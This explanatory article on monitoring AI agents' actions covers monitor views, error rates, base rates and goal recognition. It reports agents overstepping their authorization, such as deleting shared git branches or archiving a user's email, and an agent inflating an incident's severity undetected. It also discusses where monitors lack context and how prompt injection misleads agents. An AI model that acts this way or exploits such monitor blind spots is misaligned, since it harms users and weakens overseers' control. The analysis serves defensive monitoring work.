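# Monitoring AI Agents' Actions with Incomplete Context

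## What an action monitor decides and what context it needs

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, make payments or send messages on someone's behalf. Some of those actions do irreversible damage, so developers often pair the agent with a monitor, a separate system (usually another AI model) that judges the agent's actions before or after they take effect. Like any classifier, a monitor can misjudge the evidence it has. It can also judge that evidence well and still be wrong because it lacks access to a fact that decides the case.

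*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor that the AI company Anthropic built for its coding agent, gives an example from the company's internal incident log. It involves git, the version-control system most programmers use. A branch in git is a separate line of work on a project, and copies of it can sit on a programmer's own machine and on a server the team shares. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched a batch of them, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its monitor to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

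Whether the deletion is acceptable depends on facts outside the command. If the user had written an hour earlier that the server was cluttered and that every branch merged before June should go, the agent would be doing what it was asked. The deletion could be wrong if the pattern also matched a colleague's unfinished work, if the user was a contractor with no authority over the server, or if the words "clean up old branches" came from a file in the project, not from the user. The agent issues exactly the same command in every case, so a monitor that reads only the command has to treat them all alike and will get some of them wrong.

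Siu, He and colleagues (2026) generalize the point in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They treat security as a relation between an action and its context, so no defense, however sophisticated, can tell two cases apart if it ignores the context in which they differ. Anthropic similarly warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that its own monitor may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the user's environment.

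### Views, verdicts and errors

A session's record is everything that happened in it: the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The monitor's view is the part of the record the monitor receives, plus any facts it gets from outside the record. The monitor uses this view to reach a verdict, which is to allow the action, block or flag it, or abstain and pass the case to a slower or better-informed reviewer. Context means any fact beyond the action itself that could change the correct verdict.

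Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by its view (always a subset of the session's messages), its cadence (the messages at which it evaluates the view) and a scoring function that turns the view into a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in their experiments. The monitor flags the first message whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Deployed monitors sometimes receive more than the session's messages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the monitor now receives the repository's current git status before any command that could discard uncommitted work. Git status would help little with the branches, since it describes the user's working copy and doesn't show who relies on a branch on the server.

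It helps to distinguish the correct verdict from the verdict that the evidence supports. Zhao and Lin (2026) use a separate function for each in *DeputyBench*, a test of agents that handle business records and payments. The first gives whether an action is in fact authorized, based on the request, the complete state of the world and the organization's rules. The second gives what the evidence so far warrants: "allow", "deny" or "unknown", where "unknown" means that acting would be premature. Zhao and Lin wrote these functions for the agent's own decisions, but they also apply to a monitor if the view takes the place of the agent's evidence. The deletion of the branches was either authorized or not, even if the most careful reading of the view yields only "unknown".

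Some monitors, including Claude Code's and the reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex, block an action before it runs. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that the Codex reviewer judges only requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent may work freely. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and so were not reviewed. The reviewer denied 7 of the other 720.

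Other monitors review actions afterwards. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reads an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, and that can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem. Stopping the conversation does not reverse any action the agent has already completed. A flag also does not establish that the agent did anything wrong. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, users should judge that by comparing the findings with what they had intended. Developers can use both kinds of monitor together. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, and separate monitors that search the transcripts of past evaluations.

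The choice matters most where harm is quick and permanent. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful up to the tool call that achieves the harmful goal. A flag after the window comes too late, because leaked data can't be recalled. In their test sessions, the median window was 10 messages when a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, and only 2 when a tool result carried the harmful instruction. In the branches example, the window is about as short as possible, because listing the branches is harmless and the next command deletes them. A later reviewer can't prevent the deletion but can read more, such as the user's reaction in the next message.

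Three measures describe how often a monitor errs. Suppose agents delete branches 1,000 times and 10 of the deletions are unacceptable. A monitor blocks 8 of those 10 and 20 of the 990 acceptable ones. Its false negative rate, the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through, is 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of acceptable actions that it blocks or flags, is about 2%. Its precision, the share of blocked or flagged actions that are unacceptable, is 8 out of 28, or 29%. So most of the actions it blocks are acceptable, even though it allows 98% of acceptable actions. Precision also falls as violations get rarer, even if the monitor stays the same. Misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in ordinary use, so Pramod and colleagues avoid scores that depend on how common it is and report the share of harmful sessions caught at a fixed false positive rate.

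### Three questions inside the word "intent"

People often ask whether an agent did what it was "intended" to do, which combines three questions that can have different answers: what the user wanted, what the agent was trying to do, and whether the action was authorized. An action is authorized if someone entitled to permit that action on that target has permitted it.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. The agent was trying to help and may even have guessed her wishes correctly, but she had asked only for suggestions. Emily finds that she has lost nothing of value, so a monitor that looked for harm would find none. Zhang and colleagues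 tested four models on 286 tasks and found that agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. On matched tasks, the rate was similar whether the unauthorized action did direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%).

An action can also be unauthorized even when the user clearly wants it. Zhao and Lin describe an employee who asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient whose verification has failed. The company's rules forbid the payment even if the employee is honest and the agent understands the request.

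A server can accept the command to delete the branches even if nobody authorized the deletion. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) separates technical permission, meaning the platform will not stop the action, from organizational delegation, meaning someone assigned the work. Software enforces only the permission. In Kanchi's example, an engineer restarts another team's service when nobody requested it. The platform allows the restart, but it still counts as an incident.

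Kanchi also built a case that passes an authorization check but perhaps should not. Two agents each own one security incident and compete for a single escalation slot, which goes to the more severe incident. One agent exaggerates the severity of its own incident and so takes the slot. The agent is authorized to set that severity, and neither of the two defenses Kanchi tested, a fixed rule checker and a model acting as judge, detected the exaggeration. To flag it, a monitor would have to assess the agent's goal or compare the stated severity with the facts of the incident.

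### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, planted instructions, and a goal of the model's own.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In the branches example, it knows the user wants a tidy project and decides for itself to delete the server's copies too. The monitor has to judge whether the user authorized that. Anthropic says this behavior is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) report that when they removed the statement of what the agent had consent to do from the prompt, Claude Code's rate of overeager actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% on otherwise identical tasks. A monitor that reads a prompt without that statement also has to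 infer what the agent was allowed to do.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it might delete a colleague's branch because it believes the branch is its own. Here too the monitor must decide whether the user authorized the action, but the answer depends on who owns the branch. The user's permission covers the agent's own branch and not the colleague's. If the agent has misread the request itself, the monitor has to work out what the user wanted. Mistakes and overeagerness can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic attributes one deletion of remote branches in its log to a misinterpreted instruction but also counts it as overeagerness.

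Planted instructions, usually called prompt injection, are commands that someone has hidden in a file, a web page or a tool's output. When the agent follows them, it carries out an attacker's wishes. To judge whether the user wanted an action, a monitor needs to know where the instruction came from.

The agent's aim matters only when deciding whether the model was pursuing a goal of its own. When Anthropic described auto mode, it said that it did not currently see models doing this in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its models had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. It called the actions misaligned, but also found that the models had never stopped trying to solve the assigned exercises. That looks more like reckless pursuit of an assigned goal than pursuit of a private one, so a reader can't determine from the word "misaligned" alone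 whether a case depends on the agent's aim.

Anthropic's monitor blocks the action whatever the cause, but the company tuned it to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, and it had real examples of both. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this emphasis is sensible, since their agents exceeded their authorization more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

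### Kinds of context, and why each may be absent

Siu, He and colleagues list six items in the context of an action: the user's prompt, the actions and results so far, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the sources whose identity the system has verified, and a map of who may access what. The list has no separate entry for the agent's reasoning, for sessions running in parallel, or for what happens after the action. A fuller list for a monitor has eight kinds of context.

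- The request. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that even an order to delete a project's temporary files is safe or unsafe depending on how that user's project works, and that no model can supply what the user left unsaid. In a long session, length limits can also push the user's earlier words out of the view.

- Authorization. Privacy is one reason for its absence, because the record that would settle the matter may itself be confidential. In 42 of the 100 tasks in DeputyBench's main set, a rule restricts what the agent may read, so looking in the wrong place is already a violation. Often the software simply does not pass the information on. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, traced the code of four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools. None of them gave the model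 a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user may do.

- Provenance, a trustworthy record of where an instruction or a value came from. Anthropic deliberately withholds tool outputs from its monitor, since attackers can plant text in them. The price is that when the agent acts on a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up.

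- The state of the environment, such as whether anyone has merged the branches. Checking the server before every command costs time and computing, so a monitor works from a partial picture. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives a condition under which such a picture is good enough: the effects that the monitor has checked must include every effect that the action will really have.

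- The agent's reasoning. Anthropic withholds this on purpose as well, so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. OpenAI divides the matter between its two systems. The one that reviews afterwards reads the reasoning, while OpenAI's *Auto-review* excludes hidden reasoning from what the blocking reviewer sees.

- Earlier or parallel sessions. A colleague may have asked another agent that morning to keep one of the branches. Systems usually split work into separate sessions, and a monitor that reads one at a time misses whatever shows only in the comparison. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) has a theorem to this effect for one class of violations. The theorem leaves open whether real agents commit them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not in the tests that accompany it.

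- Local norms: which servers the team trusts, which branches count as production, how long old work stays. Somebody has to write these down, and that costs effort. Claude Code's monitor at first trusts only the working directory and the servers already configured for the project. In its configuration guide Anthropic notes that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean that the monitor lacks context.

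- Later consequences. These do not exist yet when a blocking monitor decides. In Kanchi's incident queue, the harm arrives when the other agent misses its deadline, some time after the false severity rating. Whether anyone needed one of the deleted branches may come out only when a colleague goes looking for it. A later reviewer can learn this, whereas a monitor that must decide before the deletion can only estimate it.

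## How missing information limits accuracy

A monitor that lacks a fact its judgment depends on has to estimate that fact from the information it has. Elementary probability limits how accurate any monitor's estimate can be, no matter how capable its model is.

### The lowest achievable error

Suppose every action is either acceptable or unacceptable, and let p be the share that are unacceptable. Let P₁(v) be the probability that the monitor sees view v when an action is unacceptable, and P₀(v) the probability that it sees v when an action is acceptable. Two sessions share a view only if they look identical to the monitor.

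Now take a single view. A share p·P₁(v) of all actions are unacceptable and look like this, and a share (1−p)·P₀(v) are acceptable and look like this. The monitor can't tell the two groups apart. If it blocks, it is wrong about the acceptable group, and if it allows, it is wrong about the unacceptable one. The best policy is to be wrong about whichever group is smaller. Adding up over all views gives the lowest error rate that any monitor can reach:

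Σᵥ min( p·P₁(v), (1−p)·P₀(v) )

A monitor can't reduce its minimum error rate by choosing between verdicts at random, because the average of two error rates is never below the smaller one. To reduce it, a developer has to change what the monitor sees so that acceptable and unacceptable actions look different more often.

The floor depends on how common violations are. A related limit does not. Suppose a monitor flags every view in some set A. Its detection rate, the share of unacceptable actions it catches, is P₁(A), and its false positive rate is P₀(A). The difference between the two is largest when A contains exactly those views that are likelier under P₁ than under P₀. Statisticians call this largest difference the total variation distance, or TV. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no view in common. So for every monitor:

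detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, applies this standard bound to checks that receive only selected variables and counters from a run. The bound covers everything a monitor receives, including any reference records. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) expresses the same limit as a cap on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations blocked and the share of acceptable actions allowed. Balanced accuracy can't exceed ½ + ½·TV, so a view with a TV distance of 0.6 allows at most 80%.

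### Identical views

If acceptable and unacceptable actions produce the same views equally often, the distance is 0 and every monitor flags both kinds at the same rate. Xiao (2026) proves a version of this for authorization in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*. If two situations have the same visible text but only one is authorized, a monitor that reads only the text will on average get one of the two right. Xiao also built 64 such pairs, in which the task, the retrieved contact details and the proposed reply matched byte for byte, but a separate policy allowed one reply and forbade the other. Giving the same verdict every time was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and a rule that used the policy was right in all 128. These results follow from how Xiao built the pairs, so they illustrate the theorem but don't measure how often such pairs occur. SudoBench also contains identical pairs.

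*The Agent Knew* (2026) proves that a monitor can't solve this problem by examining the agent's internal activations if the agent hasn't yet read the deciding fact. The activations depend only on the agent's weights and the text it has processed, so they have the same distribution in both situations. In the branches example, if neither the agent nor the monitor has looked up who owns the branches, the activations contain no information about the answer, and someone still has to look it up.

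The comparison with a coin toss assumes that the two cases are equally common. When only 2% of actions are unacceptable, a monitor that allows everything is right 98% of the time, even if both cases look identical to it. But it catches none of the unacceptable actions, so a monitor's overall accuracy is not very informative on its own.

Xu tested language models as monitors in this position. In the test, an assistant serves several customers from a shared system and tells one of them a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The monitor must decide whether the detail belongs to that customer or leaked from another. Xu drew both customers' details from the same small pool and assigned them by a fair coin flip, so the transcript contained no evidence either way and no monitor could beat chance. All nine models performed at chance. Average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as Xu lengthened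 the transcript from 2 turns to 64. When Xu told the models to imagine how a second run would have gone and compare it with the actual one, accuracy was 50.4%.

When Xu let the models answer that they could not verify the case, they did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless sessions. Both models had the same evidence, so the difference reflects their default tendencies to approve or block. A developer who saw only the rate of missed leaks, or only the rate of wrongly blocked sessions, could mistake such a tendency for skill.

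### Why removing context cannot help an ideal monitor

If a developer removes part of what the monitor sees, such as the user's earlier messages, the best rule for the reduced view can be no more accurate than the best rule for the full view. A monitor with the full view can apply any rule for the reduced view by ignoring the earlier messages. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that no processing of data can increase the distance between two distributions. Deleting, truncating and adding noise all count as processing. So does having another model summarize a long session, unless that model also looks up facts of its own.

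The statistician David Blackwell proved a stronger result in the early 1950s. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives it as three equivalent statements about two sources of information:

- The second source is a garbled version of the first, meaning that someone with only the first could produce the second by adding noise.
- Every strategy that is possible with the second is also possible with the first.
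- Every decision-maker does at least as well with the first, whatever the prior probabilities and whatever the costs of error.

The argument about ignoring the earlier messages shows that the first statement implies the third. The converse is harder to prove, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves it with a separating-hyperplane argument. The converse implies that if neither view is a garbled version of the other, each is better for some decision problem.

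Suppose one monitor flags half of all unauthorized actions and no authorized ones, while another flags all unauthorized actions and half of the authorized ones. Both have a distance of 0.5. The first is better if violations are rare and false alarms cause serious problems, and the second is better if a single miss would be a disaster. Blackwell's ordering can't rank them, so a developer who can use only one has to know how much harm each kind of error would do.

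The gain in accuracy from adding context is also limited. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that reading an agent's chain of thought as well as the prompt can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information the chain of thought carries about the correct verdict beyond what the prompt contains. If the prompt leaves the verdict at 50–50, the chain of thought must supply at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%, out of a possible 1 bit.

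Blackwell's theorem, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) states it, is limited to decision problems with a single player. If the agent behaves differently depending on what the monitor reads, changing the monitor's view also changes P₁ and P₀. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, analyzes this situation as an economic contract. More informative monitoring gives the designer more options, but how the designer uses the information can change the agent's incentives. The theorem also assumes an ideal monitor, and real monitors sometimes perform better with less input.

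### A worked example

This invented example shows how much one missing fact can matter. Agents take 10,000 actions, of which 200 (2%) are unauthorized. Bulk deletions make up 90% of the unauthorized actions and 30% of the authorized ones. An approval ticket exists for 5% of the unauthorized actions (perhaps for different branches from those the agent acted on) and for 95% of the authorized ones. Within each group, whether an action has a ticket is independent of whether it is a bulk deletion.

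A monitor that sees only the command and flags every bulk deletion catches 180 of the 200 unauthorized actions, but it also flags 2,940 of the 9,800 authorized ones, so its precision is 5.8%. A monitor that also sees the ticket system can limit its flags to bulk deletions without a ticket. It catches 171 unauthorized actions, 9 fewer than the first monitor, but flags only 147 authorized ones, which raises precision to 53.8%.

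| Rule | Caught (of 200) | False alarms | Precision | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Flag every bulk deletion | 180 | 2,940 | 5.8% | 0.60 |
| Flag bulk deletions without a ticket | 171 | 147 | 53.8% | 0.84 |
| Flag every action without a ticket | 190 | 490 | 27.9% | 0.90 |

The distance between the two distributions rises from 0.6 to 0.9 when the monitor can see tickets. The rule that reaches 0.9 flags every action without a ticket, whether or not it is a bulk deletion. That rule has the largest gap between detection and false positive rates, but only about half the precision of the rule described above. The distance measures the largest gap possible with the information the monitor can see, not which rule is best to use.

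Seeing the ticket lowers the error floor only slightly, from 200 to 176. A monitor that sees only the command makes the fewest errors by never flagging anything, which misses all 200 violations. A monitor that also sees the ticket makes the fewest errors by flagging bulk deletions without a ticket, which produces 147 false alarms and 29 misses. These totals count a false alarm and a missed violation as equally bad, but few developers would consider them so.

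The ticket's value also depends on the assumption that missing tickets and bulk deletions are independent. People may forget to file a ticket mainly when they are doing a big cleanup. If all 490 authorized actions without a ticket were bulk deletions, the rule that flags bulk deletions without a ticket would raise 490 false alarms instead of 147, and its precision would fall to about 26%. A developer who multiplies the strengths of two signals without checking whether they are independent can greatly overestimate their combined strength.

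### The base-rate problem

The command-only monitor catches 90% of violations, but its precision is only 5.8% because the base rate, the share of all actions that are violations, is low. Without any evidence about an action, the odds that it is unauthorized are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A bulk deletion is three times as common among unauthorized actions as among authorized ones, so observing one raises the odds to 3 to 49, a probability of 5.8%. A missing ticket is 19 times as common among unauthorized actions, so observing that as well raises the odds to 57 to 49, a probability of 53.8%.

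In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described the same problem in systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson's example is a site with a few dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting about 10 records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If its false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Missing some intrusions lowers the share of real alarms much less. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of alarms are real even if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions.

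Axelsson assumed these figures rather than measuring them, but for any rare event, precision depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. That helps explain why context is so valuable to an action monitor. In the worked example, the ticket let the monitor clear most of the authorized bulk deletions, which reduced false alarms, but it did not help the monitor catch more bulk deletions.

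Low precision also affects the people who read the alarms. Axelsson cites studies of industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. By that standard, the command-only monitor is useless to a human reviewer because 94% of its alarms are false, and even the most precise rule in the table is borderline, with a precision of 46%. Axelsson notes that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

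Developers can also raise the base rate by filtering actions before review. If only bulk deletions reach a reviewer, 5.8% of the 3,120 reviewed actions are unauthorized, compared with 2% of the original 10,000, but the 20 unauthorized actions that weren't bulk deletions are never reviewed. The sandbox around OpenAI's Codex may have a similar effect, since only requests to leave it reach the reviewer, though this depends on whether violations are concentrated in those requests.

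### When the probability is high enough to block

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the base-rate problem as one of cost. Acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, but a detector is worthless if everyone ignores its alarms. The paper uses a simple rule to strike a balance between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all.

Let q be the probability that an action is unacceptable, given the view. Let c_block be the cost of blocking an acceptable action and c_miss the cost of allowing an unacceptable one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1−q)·c_block, and allowing has an expected cost of q·c_miss. Blocking is cheaper when q·c_miss is larger than (1−q)·c_block, which rearranges to:

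q > c_block / (c_block + c_miss)

If a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the rule minimizes the number of errors. The threshold falls to 9.1% if a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrongful block, and to 2.0% if it is 50 times as bad.

In the worked example, these two thresholds lead to different rules. Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 10 and a wrongful block as a loss of 1. A bulk deletion has a 5.8% chance of being unauthorized, which is below the 9.1% threshold, so the command-only monitor should allow everything, for a total loss of 2,000. A monitor that also sees tickets should block bulk deletions that lack one, which reduces the loss to 437. If a miss instead counts as a loss of 50, the command-only monitor should block every bulk deletion, for a loss of 3,940, and the monitor that sees tickets should block every action that lacks one, for a loss of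 990. Looking up the tickets is therefore worthwhile only if it adds a loss of no more than 1,563 in the first case or 2,950 in the second.

The threshold can differ from one action to the next. Deleting a branch that nobody can restore has a high c_miss, so a small probability is enough to justify a block. The same probability would not justify blocking the renaming of a local file. But lowering the threshold also blocks more legitimate actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes this tradeoff for a guard that checks whether a user has authorized an action. If the guard requires very explicit confirmation, it allows fewer unauthorized actions but rejects more legitimate authorizations. Adding relevant context, unlike changing the threshold, can reduce both kinds of error.

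The rule requires a reliable probability, which most monitors don't produce. A suspicion score of 7 out of 10, like those from Pramod and colleagues' monitors, doesn't mean a 70% chance that the action is unacceptable. To use the rule, a developer has to measure on labelled cases how often actions with that score are unacceptable, and that share will itself change with the base rate. Developers of intrusion detection systems face the same difficulty. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) notes that setting thresholds optimally would require knowing how the system's data are distributed both in normal operation and under attack.

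### The limit of the view and the shortfall of the monitor

The discussion so far has assumed an ideal monitor. A real monitor can also make mistakes that it had enough information to avoid, and those need a different remedy.

Xu's experiment separates errors caused by missing information from errors caused by the monitor itself. At one extreme, as described above, the views are identical and no monitor can beat chance. At the other, a leaked detail is plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type where a delivery address should be. The distance between the views is then 1, and a 20-line program that checks the value against a list of valid ones scores 100%. The nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Since the view contained everything they needed, their average shortfall of about 39 points was due entirely to their own errors.

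Xu removed much of that shortfall by adding one sentence that asked whether the stated value was of the right kind for the field. The average across seven models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence made no difference when the views were identical (50.3% before, 49.2% after). The models, which ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were all well behind the best models of late 2026, so the size of the shortfall may be out of date. The result for identical views still holds because it doesn't depend on the model.

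Xu attributes part of the shortfall to missing knowledge and part to poor use of the evidence. A monitor may see a decisive clue without knowing that it is decisive. Developers can put some of the missing context in the monitor's standing instructions, such as which branches count as production, because it is usually the same in every session. They can't do this for facts that vary from case to case, such as whether the user approved today's deletion.

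Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall differently. Their monitor reads the prompt and the agent's chain of thought and must judge a property of the agent's output, such as whether its code cheats on the tests, without seeing that output. An ideal monitor would work out how likely each possible output is, given the reasoning, and then judge each one correctly. A real monitor can fail at either step:

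- The information gap measures how far the monitor's predictions of the agent's output are from the agent's true behavior.
- The elicitation error measures how far the monitor's judgment of a given output is from the correct judgment.

An information gap in this sense means that the monitor misunderstands the agent whose reasoning it is reading, not that facts are missing from the monitor's view.

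Anwar and colleagues measure both errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another. Let ε be the average divergence between the ideal monitor's probabilities for the verdict and the real monitor's. They prove that ε is at most the sum of the information gap and the elicitation error, and that:

accuracy of the ideal monitor − accuracy of the real monitor ≤ √(2ε)

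An ε of 0.005 guarantees that the real monitor's accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the ideal monitor's, and an ε of 0.02 guarantees 20 points. Above 0.5, the bound guarantees nothing. A monitor can still perform well when ε is large. For example, if the true probability of a violation is 95% and the monitor estimates 60%, it still reaches the right verdict at a threshold of 50%. The bound applies to plain accuracy, so it doesn't carry over directly to a monitor that blocks actions at a 2% probability of a violation, where a small error in the estimate can change the verdict.

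The split into two errors assumes a causal model in which the property being monitored depends only on the prompt and the output. This assumption fits cheating on tests, which is visible in the code, better than it fits authorization. If the agent notes in its reasoning that a colleague owns the branch, that reasoning affects the verdict in a way that the prompt and the command don't. The √(2ε) bound still holds, because its proof only compares two sets of probabilities for the same view, but the split doesn't follow. Anwar and colleagues doubt whether their causal model applies when the monitor is looking for a property of the agent's computation, such as awareness of its situation. The same doubt seems to apply to the agent's intent.

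Where the split applies, developers can use it to decide what to fix. They can narrow the information gap by choosing a monitor that predicts the agent well, or by adapting one to samples of the agent's behavior. In theory, using the agent's own model as the monitor removes the gap. To reduce elicitation error, they need a more capable monitor, more computation or better instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, and the effect of Xu's single sentence is consistent with that.

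Developers rarely know P₁ and P₀, so they usually can't calculate the limit of a view. They can still test whether a monitor lacks a fact or a way to use it, as Xu did in the harder version of the leak test, where the transcript alone contains no evidence. Xu ran the same request again with a different customer's data in the shared system, so that a leaked value would probably change. The models averaged 50.5% with only the original transcript, 65.8% when they also saw the second run, and 90.0% when they were also given a rule for comparing the runs. Someone who added only the second run might have concluded from the modest gain that the extra information was of little use.

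## Inferring intent from an incomplete record

A monitor usually has to infer an agent's goal from the actions the monitor can see. Researchers in automated planning call this problem goal recognition and studied it for decades before language-model agents existed. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as inferring an observed agent's goal from a partial sequence of its actions.

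### Planning run backwards

A planner is a program that takes a goal and searches for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches it. Goal recognition is the reverse problem, in which an observer sees part of the sequence and looks for the goal that best explains it. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) showed that an unmodified planner can solve this problem. For each candidate goal, the observer runs the planner twice, to find the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and the most efficient plan that doesn't. The more efficient the first plan is relative to the second, the better the goal explains the agent's actions.

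Let Δ be that saving, meaning the cost of the cheapest plan without the observed actions minus the cost of the cheapest plan with them. (Ramírez and Geffner use the opposite sign.) The probability of the observation, given the goal, is then:

P(observation | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The constant β describes how strongly the agent prefers plans that take less effort. The probability is 50% if the observed action saves no effort, approaches 100% as the saving grows, and approaches 0% if the action is a large detour. The observer uses Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with a prior probability for each goal.

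Suppose an agent is working on a failed deployment. The monitor assigns a 99% probability to the goal of fixing the deployment and 1% to the goal of collecting credentials. Let β be 1. The agent reads a file of credentials and then sends it to an outside address.

| Action | Saving if collecting credentials | Saving if fixing the deployment | Probability of the action under each goal | Probability that the agent is collecting credentials |
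|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1% |
| Reads the file | 4 | 0 | 98.2% and 50% | 2% |
| Sends it outside | 4 | −4 | 98.2% and 1.8% | 52% |

Reading the file is weak evidence that the agent is collecting credentials, because an agent fixing the deployment would read it half the time. Even if an agent collecting credentials would always read the file, seeing the read could only double the odds that the agent is collecting them. Sending the file is about 55 times as likely if the agent is collecting credentials as it is if the agent is fixing the deployment. If a missed violation is 10 times as bad as a wrongful block, the monitor should block an action when the probability of a violation exceeds 9.1%, so it should allow the agent to read the file but block it from sending the file.

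The 52% depends on several assumptions, including independence. Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if, for a given goal, reading the file makes sending it neither more nor less likely. That is false here, because an agent can't send the contents of a file without reading it. Once the monitor has seen the agent send the file, the read adds no information, and the probability should be 36%. Ramírez and Geffner avoid this error by calculating one saving for the whole observed sequence.

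The result also depends heavily on β. With the same savings, a β of 0.5 gives 12% and a β of 2 gives 98%. A developer who hasn't measured how consistently the agent chooses efficient plans can therefore get almost any answer.

The formula also considers only an optimal plan of each kind and ignores how many such plans there are. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if a goal has four optimal plans and only one fits the observation, their formula gives the observation a probability of 50%, where 25% would be more natural. Suppose that only one in ten of the optimal ways to fix the deployment involves reading the credentials file. Reading it should then raise the probability of credential collection to about 9%, not 2%.

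Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on a simulated hacker who might break into servers, vandalize them, steal information or do some combination of these. Each problem had 15 candidate goals, and the hacker's shortest plan was about 20 actions long. When the observer saw 10% of the actions, the true goal always ranked as most likely, though an average of 1.8 goals tied for first place. At 50%, the true goal always ranked first with no ties. But the hacker always followed an optimal plan, and the observer had a complete list of possible goals. Those goals were also all hostile, whereas an action monitor mostly has to distinguish hostile goals from ordinary work.

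The method also requires the observer to know the full starting situation, which a monitor with missing context often doesn't. If the deployment failed because a login had expired, for example, looking for another credential would be an easy way to fix it, but a monitor that didn't know the login had expired would miscalculate how much effort that saved.

Speed is another obstacle. With a planner that guarantees lowest-cost plans, each hacker problem took between 26 seconds and 3 minutes on average, on the hardware of the time. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* describes a faster method based on landmarks, which are actions that any agent with a given goal must eventually take. The observer works out each goal's landmarks in advance, then counts how many the agent has reached. Language models can also recognize goals. They rely on what they learned in training about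 how people pursue such goals, rather than calculating costs.

### When waiting helps and when it never will

More observations often make an agent's goal clear. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six goals. After 3 steps, three goals are about equally likely, but after 11, only the true one remains plausible. A monitor that is unsure of an agent's goal could therefore wait for more actions, but this works only if those actions would differ between goals and come before the harm.

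Control engineers study a similar question about machines with hidden faults. In 1995, Sampath and colleagues defined a system as diagnosable if an observer can always detect a fault within a limited number of events after it happens. A system isn't diagnosable if a run with the fault and a run without it can produce the same observations indefinitely.

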